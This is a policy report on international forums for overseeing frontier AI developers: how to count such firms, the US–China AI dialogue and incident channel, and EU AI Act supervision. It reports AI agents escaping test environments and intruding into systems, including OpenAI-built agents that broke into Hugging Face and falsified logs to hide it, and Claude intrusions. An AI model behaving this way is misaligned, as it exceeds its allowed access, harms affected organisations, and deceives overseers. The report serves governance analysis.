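# International forums for overseeing frontier AI developers, and how they would cope with more companies

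## Which companies are frontier developers, and what a forum of states could do

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and nearly all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. People use these models almost everywhere, so a flaw in one, or a criminal's use of it, can do harm in countries whose governments have no authority over its developer. Only a company's home state, where it is based and whose law therefore binds it directly, can order it to open its records, change its training methods or stop work. Governments have begun to look for joint arrangements in response. A forum is a standing arrangement of this kind, in which governments, with or without companies, agree rules, exchange information or check compliance.

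Such a forum might need two governments, a few, or nearly all of them, depending largely on how many frontier developers there are and where they are. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The number of such companies ranges from two to sixteen, depending on how "near" is measured.

In an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, said that American companies "can all be brought under the same law", so each can take a costly precaution knowing that its rivals must take it too. He saw no such mechanism between the United States and China.

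Other states have some leverage. They can attach conditions to sales in their own market, as the European Union does for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or withhold something the company needs, as the United States does through export controls on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November 2026, relays a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly delayed its releases because it had less access to such chips. This sort of pressure can slow a foreign company down, but the government applying it still can't see what the company is building and has no say in how carefully the company tests it.

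### What training produces

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that are close to random. A computer feeds the model trillions of small fragments of text, called tokens, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks.

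The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it took. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, but the finished weights are easy to copy, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models) and others keep them on their own servers ("closed" models). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, found in data up to December 2025 that nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and that frontier US models were closed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter export controls,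 observes that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. This matters for oversight because a home state can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

### Counting by training computation

The simplest way to decide which companies fall under a forum is to set a fixed threshold of training computation. Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. The 33 models came from twelve developers. Seven are American (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (Aramco).

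The list dates from mid-2025, so twelve is a minimum. Epoch AI's later data includes a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025. If that is right, Alibaba would be the thirteenth company. Epoch AI also projected that about 30 models would exceed even a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP, by the start of 2027.

Few developers publish their training compute totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. When the inputs needed to calculate a total are secret, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of Epoch's tables also give different figures for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26. Both are well above the threshold, but the largest listed models from Aramco, Huawei and Inflection are at 1.0 or 1.1 × 10^25, so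 close to the threshold that a small error could put them on the wrong side of it.

More seriously, computation has become a poor guide to capability across companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese developers, are not among the twelve. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than half the threshold. It scored higher on Epoch's capability index than Grok-3, which had used about eighty times as much computation earlier that year. A forum with a 10^25 FLOP threshold would have included Aramco but not Moonshot.

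A relative threshold moves with the largest training run or the best model to date. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier models as those in the top five by training computation at the time of release. Such a rule keeps the caseload small however many companies pass 10^25. But a company cannot be sure whether its next model will qualify, since that depends on what its rivals have released by then, and ranking by computation still misses developers that build capable models with less of it.

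### Counting by distance from the best model

Measuring capability directly avoids some of this. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Harder tests carry more information, and a model needs results on at least four tests to get a score. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and the gap between two models can be converted into time. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven points below the best is about six months behind.

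The table applies that conversion to each company's best score in the data of 1 September 2026. It also lists leading models' November scores on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The two scales are unrelated.

| Home state | Company | Best model and Epoch score, 1 Sept 2026 | Months behind the best | Artificial Analysis score, Nov 2026 | On Epoch's mid-2025 list above 10^25 FLOP |
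|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 0 | 65 | yes |
| United States | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | under 1 | 62 | yes |
| United States | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 | 4.6 | 60 | yes |
| United States | xAI | Grok 4.6, 156.2 | 5.4 | – | yes |
| United States | Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 | 6.3 | – | yes |
| United States | Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small, 150.2 | 10.6 | – | no |
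| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 143.1 | 16.6 | – | yes |
| United States | Inflection | no score | – | – | yes |
| China | Moonshot | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 4.4 | 47 | no |
| China | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.4 | 5.2 | – | no |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, 155.2 | 6.3 | – | no |
| China | Z.ai | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 9.0 | – | yes |
| China | MiniMax | MiniMax-M3, 147.8 | 12.6 | – | no |
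| China | ByteDance | no score | – | – | yes |
| China | Huawei | no score | – | – | yes |
| France | Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5, 142.5 | 17.1 | – | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | no score | – | – | yes |

If "near" means within three months of the best model, there were two frontier developers in September 2026, both American. Extending the limit to six months gives six companies, nine months gives nine, and a year gives ten. The closest company from a third country was Mistral, about seventeen months behind.

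These counts are uncertain. The 90% interval around a leading model's score spans about three points either way, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and Z.ai only just makes the nine-month cutoff. The counts also depend on when they are taken. Google's best scored model in September was one of its smaller Flash models, but by November a new Gemini had brought the company close to the top of the other index. A forum that admitted companies based on capability would need to average scores over several releases, or companies would move in and out as new models launched. The index also has no score for ByteDance, which may belong near the top of the Chinese list.

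### Counting by who has signed

A third way to count frontier developers is by who has signed existing pledges, though that depends on willingness and invitation as much as capability. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, has six company signatories, all American. NDTV Profit named them that month as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia is well behind the others as a developer, though it sells most of them chips. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, began with sixteen signatories: nine from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, China (Zhipu) and France. Two of them, Samsung and IBM, have no model in Epoch's capability table.

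| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^25 FLOP (list of mid-2025) | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Within 3 months of the best model, Sept 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Within 6 months | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Within 9 months | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Within 12 months | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Signed the White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First signatories at Seoul, 2024 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 16 |

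Commentators' informal lists vary just as much, especially for China. In early 2025 Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one Chinese company, DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to China's six leading AI firms. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese companies. Gul may overstate how many of these are close to the frontier, but the leading companies do change. Moonshot, now first among the Chinese companies on Epoch's index, was not in Amodei's count eighteen months earlier.

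### How large the gaps are

The leading American companies have similar scores. Less than one point separated Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch's index in September, well within the margin of error. In November, Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order changes with the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, although Mynavi News adds that the comparison leaves out nine tasks in which a substitute model had taken over from Fable 5.2.

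Estimates of the gap between the United States and China vary much more. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long ago the best US score was last no higher than the best Chinese score on that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025 and never fell below four. It was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

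The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, level with GPT-5, after testing it on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has its own political agenda, and that Artificial Analysis's figures show a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. Epoch's index independently supports CAISI's estimate of the size of the gap, though, with DeepSeek V4 Pro scoring 149.2 and GPT-5 scoring 150.

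Kimi K3 then narrowed the gap to four or five months in the summer of 2026, but American releases that autumn seem to have widened it again. By late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points. Fable 5.2 had 65, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, was about ten points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but notes that a recent change in the index's method had put the Chinese models somewhat further behind.

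Together, the estimates in months suggest that Chinese models lagged American ones by between four and nine months during 2026. Two comparisons of test scores appear to contradict this. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March. The estimates in months deserve more weight here because, when the best models all score near the top of a test, a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder to well-known tests, which would inflate the Chinese models' scores.

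### Four tasks and three shapes

The least demanding task for a forum is exchanging information between governments about accidents, test results or plans. For example, governments can agree on an incident channel, through which one warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. The White House announced a hotline of this kind with China in September 2026. Companies do not have to change what they do, but each government must know what is happening inside its own companies to have anything to share.

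Setting standards means agreeing on what developers should do, such as which dangers to test for before release or how to protect model weights from theft. Someone then has to turn the standards into law or persuade companies to follow them.

Verification means that outsiders check whether a declared fact is true or a promised limit is being kept, which requires access to models, records and perhaps chips. One way to provide this access is through embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some. It did so voluntarily. Verification would be much harder in a forum that included rival states, because an inspector who can see enough to verify a claim may also see enough to steal a method.

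The most demanding task is to restrict developers, by capping the size of training runs, delaying releases or banning a practice. In the same essay, Amodei outlines American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. A restriction agreed among states needs verification, since each government will want proof that the others are complying too.

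A home state's absence harms a restriction more than an information exchange. The exchange loses only that state's reports, but under a restriction the absent state's companies can catch up while everyone else waits, so it matters how many months behind they are. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. On the September scores, that lead was about five points, which Chinese developers would make up in four or five months at the frontier's usual pace.

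The true figure could be higher. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up partly by distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. Several of the companies deny this, but if it is true, an American pause would slow them too. Anthropic aims for a lead of 12 to 24 months. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer, and she suspects they would keep changing their answer for fear of losing a race.

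Forums also differ in membership. A bilateral forum has two member states, a small-group forum is limited to a few states chosen for their influence on the issue, and a universal forum is open to all states. Based on the September index, a bilateral forum of the United States and China would cover every developer within a year of the frontier through just two legal systems. But either member could end the forum by leaving.

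A small group might add states whose developers are behind the frontier, such as France, or states that control key supplies. Anthropic credits the American lead in computing partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, without which nobody could make the most advanced chips in quantity. A universal forum would give a voice to countries that only use the models, which is most countries. They bear part of the risk and may resent rules made without them. But so many states would be slow to agree, and a universal body without the United States or China would have no legal power over that country's half of the industry.

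### Overseeing companies or overseeing states

A forum can oversee developers directly or through their governments. Under direct oversight, the forum's own staff examine a company, test its models and tell it what to correct. They need a legal right to do this, and only the company's home state can grant one that the company cannot revoke. Under indirect oversight, each home state regulates its own companies, and the forum checks whether the state has suitable laws, whether its regulator has the staff and powers to enforce them, and whether the state's reports are accurate. If a company breaks a rule, the other members complain to its government.

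Under direct oversight, the forum would have to carry out another set of inspections for every new frontier developer, whereas under indirect oversight its work would grow with the number of home states. Widening the cutoff on Epoch's index from three months to twelve raises the number of companies from two to ten, but the number of states only from one to two. Moonshot's arrival at the frontier would have given Beijing another company to oversee without adding a member to the forum.

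The drawback of an indirect forum is that its members depend on what each government knows and chooses to share. According to Anthropic, only three of thirteen leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. For the other ten, a foreign partner would have to rely on whatever Chinese regulators had found out and were willing to pass on.

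## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have begun a bilateral forum for exchanging information, the least demanding of the four tasks. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel, but by early December they had apparently published no rules for using the channel.

### How the talks began

The two governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva the following year. The Geneva talks went badly, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold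 China back. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

The two governments agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found little interest.

That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that many people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

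Trade negotiators took over the AI talks from the diplomats and science officials who had run the earlier ones. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai point out that the trade teams meet often and offer a fairly stable channel, but they also expected the change to pull the AI talks towards export controls. The first session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, and a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce announced it on 24 September, according to Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The session preceded that week's Washington summit between Presidents Xi Jinping and Trump.

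### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September. It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue would next meet by November.

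China's Ministry of Commerce announced the same two things but called them an AI dialogue and a channel for "AI-related incidents", according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry placed the dialogue within the trade consultation mechanism, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks. It said the next session is due by the end of November.

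The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese ministry kept to "AI", and *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, put the American term in quotation marks. Trump still maintained in November that Xi liked the term too.

American officials use both terms for the same technology, so the disagreement may make no practical difference. But a government that wanted an excuse not to send an alert might argue that the channel did not cover an ordinary model because it was not "super intelligence".

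### What happened in November

Bessent described Washington's aims for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two governments to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. That would take the dialogue beyond accident warnings and towards standards, though he was describing an American expectation, not an agreed text. He added that neither country should "harbor illusions" about their differences.

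Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control at all times, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua relayed by Global Times (2026).

American officials claimed that the leaders had agreed to more. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks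 included it. The governments would also have to decide which military actions count as major, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel, so the evidence for them is stronger than for either of the Shenzhen claims.

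It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a readout, and no news report had surfaced to confirm the meeting.

China's Ministry of Commerce usually announces such meetings quickly. It disclosed the September AI session within days, and on 19 November it reported that the Board of Trade, a new body for tariff talks, had met by video six days earlier (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The ministry also described the first session of the board's agriculture group as candid and constructive (UA.News, *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*). The lack of any similar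 announcement about AI suggests that the November session was postponed, but the two sides may have met privately or treated the Shenzhen summit as that session.

### Following an alert through the channel

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out multistep tasks on its own. The agent escapes its test environment and gets into the appointment system of a Chinese hospital group. The table lists each step the alert would take from the company to Beijing and what the two governments have published about it.

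| Step | In this example | Published US–China rule |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the incident | Security staff trace the agent to the hospital group's servers | None |
| The company reports to its government | The developer informs a US agency | None; any duty to report depends on domestic law |
| The government applies a threshold | Officials decide whether the intrusion is serious enough to disclose | None |
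| The government alerts the other side | Washington sends Beijing a warning | Agreement to have a channel, with no published procedure |
| The other side responds | Beijing warns the hospitals and asks for technical details | None |

The first step can fail before either government learns of an incident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. A Chinese developer whose open-weight model is running on someone else's computer may also have no way of knowing that it has attacked an American hospital.

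Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Without a legal duty to report, a developer might prefer to repair the damage quietly, especially if disclosure could lead to lawsuits or delay a product.

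The threshold for alerts could decide whether Beijing hears about the hospital intrusion. Triolo considers unauthorised access by an autonomous agent a likely trigger, and under that rule Washington would send an alert as soon as it learned that the agent was inside. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that only copied appointment records might never meet that threshold. Waiting for harm would produce fewer alerts, but they would arrive after the period when a warning could help most.

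EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Triolo suggests using technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but a call between presidents would do little to help a hospital that needs to know which login details to cancel.

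The two governments may find it hardest to agree on what the response should include. Beijing would want to know how the agent got in, what it copied and whether other copies were still running. Those details could also expose the developer's methods or a weakness that Chinese hackers could use elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could agree in advance on the minimum to share, perhaps the affected addresses and the steps needed to shut the agent out, and leave the explanation of how the model works for later.

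### Is a forum of two enough?

The main argument for limiting the channel to two members is that, as of September 2026, they had authority over every developer within a year of the frontier. If Washington and Beijing each required their companies to report incidents, the channel would cover all of these developers. No third government could block an agreement, and the two governments agreed on a channel in September, only about four months after the Beijing summit in May.

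Some American analysts doubt that the two governments can do much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He thought the United States was ahead, but that China was close enough to think it could catch up. He still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks and built some confidence. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the May summit, expecting future meetings to manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts.

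The suspicion is mutual. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they predicted further American controls, according to Asia Times (2026). A joint limit on training is unlikely for now because each side would suspect the other of using it to gain ground. An incident channel needs less trust, since a government can act on a rival's warning if the warning helps it protect its own hospitals.

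Chip controls are the most immediate strain on the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent therefore leads the US side of the dialogue while his own department helps write US chip policy, and the Chinese ministry that announces the dialogue's sessions also has to protest against the restrictions.

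The new rule did not stop the leaders from meeting or Xi from calling for closer coordination on AI, so the relationship could withstand at least that much friction. But Ng reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade mechanism, a breakdown over tariffs could end it too, or tempt one side to withhold AI talks as leverage.

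The arrangement does not let either country inspect the other's developers, whereas Argentina and Brazil have a joint inspectorate for their nuclear plants. This weakness is manageable when an alert arrives; in the hospital example, China could check the affected servers itself. But if no alerts arrived, China could not tell whether American companies had had no accidents, whether they had failed to notice them, or whether the US government had decided not to share them. It also could not verify a US claim that an intrusion was accidental.

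Shared definitions would help with some of this, even without inspections. The two sides could review past incidents and agree which would have required an alert, what counted as an autonomous action and when an attempted intrusion became serious. A common phrase can easily hide a disagreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two sides define "strategic stability" differently.

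In the Chinese publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes going further and having the dialogue take up what developers must do before releasing a system. This is close to Bessent's hope of exchanging testing methods, and is a plausible next subject for the two governments. Comparing methods would be much easier than agreeing on binding duties, though, since each government could keep its own rules and share only what it chose.

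Even a well-run channel would leave other countries dependent on the US and Chinese governments for information. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Nothing published about the US–China channel would entitle Australia to a warning, and Australia is not part of the channel, so it could not use it to request one. Washington or Beijing could pass alerts on, but a country that wanted a legal right to information would have to get it elsewhere, perhaps by requiring companies to share it as a condition of selling AI models in its market.

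## The European Union's shared supervision of general-purpose AI models

Companies must already provide safety information to sell advanced AI models in the European Union (EU). The EU's 2024 AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, makes one body, the AI Office, responsible for supervising the companies that develop these models. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Of the twelve such companies on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Mistral has its headquarters in an EU country.

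Under the AI Act, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the products their developers build on them, while national authorities handle most other AI systems (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). A developer of general-purpose models therefore deals with one supervisor instead of 27, and a small state does not need its own staff of model testers. The member states keep some say in the Office's work through the AI Board, where each has a representative. Under Article 92, the Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but it does not need the Board's consent.

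### Which models face the strictest rules

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a scale that matters to the whole EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

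Article 52 requires the developer itself to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's drafters expected companies to know before training ends, because they reserve chips for large training runs well in advance. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model months before it goes on sale.

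A developer can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the argument must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Its criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can operate, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. This power could correct the main fault of a threshold based on computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, is below the threshold, but the Commission could still designate it. Moonshot could ask for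 a reassessment six months later if it had new reasons.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models. No list appeared to be public by early December 2026, so outsiders can only estimate how many models the rules cover. In 2024 the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* referred to "a handful of companies". Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 models is a better guide, though some developers may not sell their models in the EU.

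The threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by a delegated act, without a new law. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU passed amendments in July 2026 postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but the consolidated text of 27 July keeps the same threshold. The Commission's research centre has studied how to classify models, though this does not seem to have led to an official proposal for a different number.

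### What developers have to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

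These duties don't specify details such as how much testing is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, fills in some of them. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept. They also report to the AI Office on each model and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. They agree to deadlines for a first incident report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some other serious harms.

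According to the news site Arab 48, the Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI said that month that it would sign only the safety chapter. A company that refuses must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. It also has no commitments under the Code to point to if it is fined, though the Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets the amount.

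Non-signatories may still be able to argue that they don't have to use outside testers. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described testing by outside experts as a duty under the Act, but Article 55 requires testing without mentioning outsiders. The Office also has to work with the developers' own terms. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that no one requires them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible and comparable without dictating them.

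### The AI Office's powers

The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It still prefers to start with informal technical talks, which its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the "first tool of choice". The table lists what the Commission can do if talks fail.

| Power | Main conditions | Known use by early December 2026 |
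|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | The information must be necessary to assess compliance | Several rounds since late August |
| Evaluate a model, with access up to its source code (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk | None reported |
| Require changes, restrict sales, or order withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | None reported |
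| Fine the developer (Article 101) | The breach must be intentional or negligent, and the developer has a right to be heard | None reported |

Article 91 requires a developer to answer the Commission's requests for information, and the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading reply even if the model turns out to be safe. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. Article 93 allows the Commission to demand specific safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model. If the developer offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

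Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. Rijo (2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### The first four months

Within a month, the Office had used its power to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab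 48. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies that received the safety questions had answered by November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude were the Office's first difficult case. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can yet count on such notice through the US–China channel. But on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the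 press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

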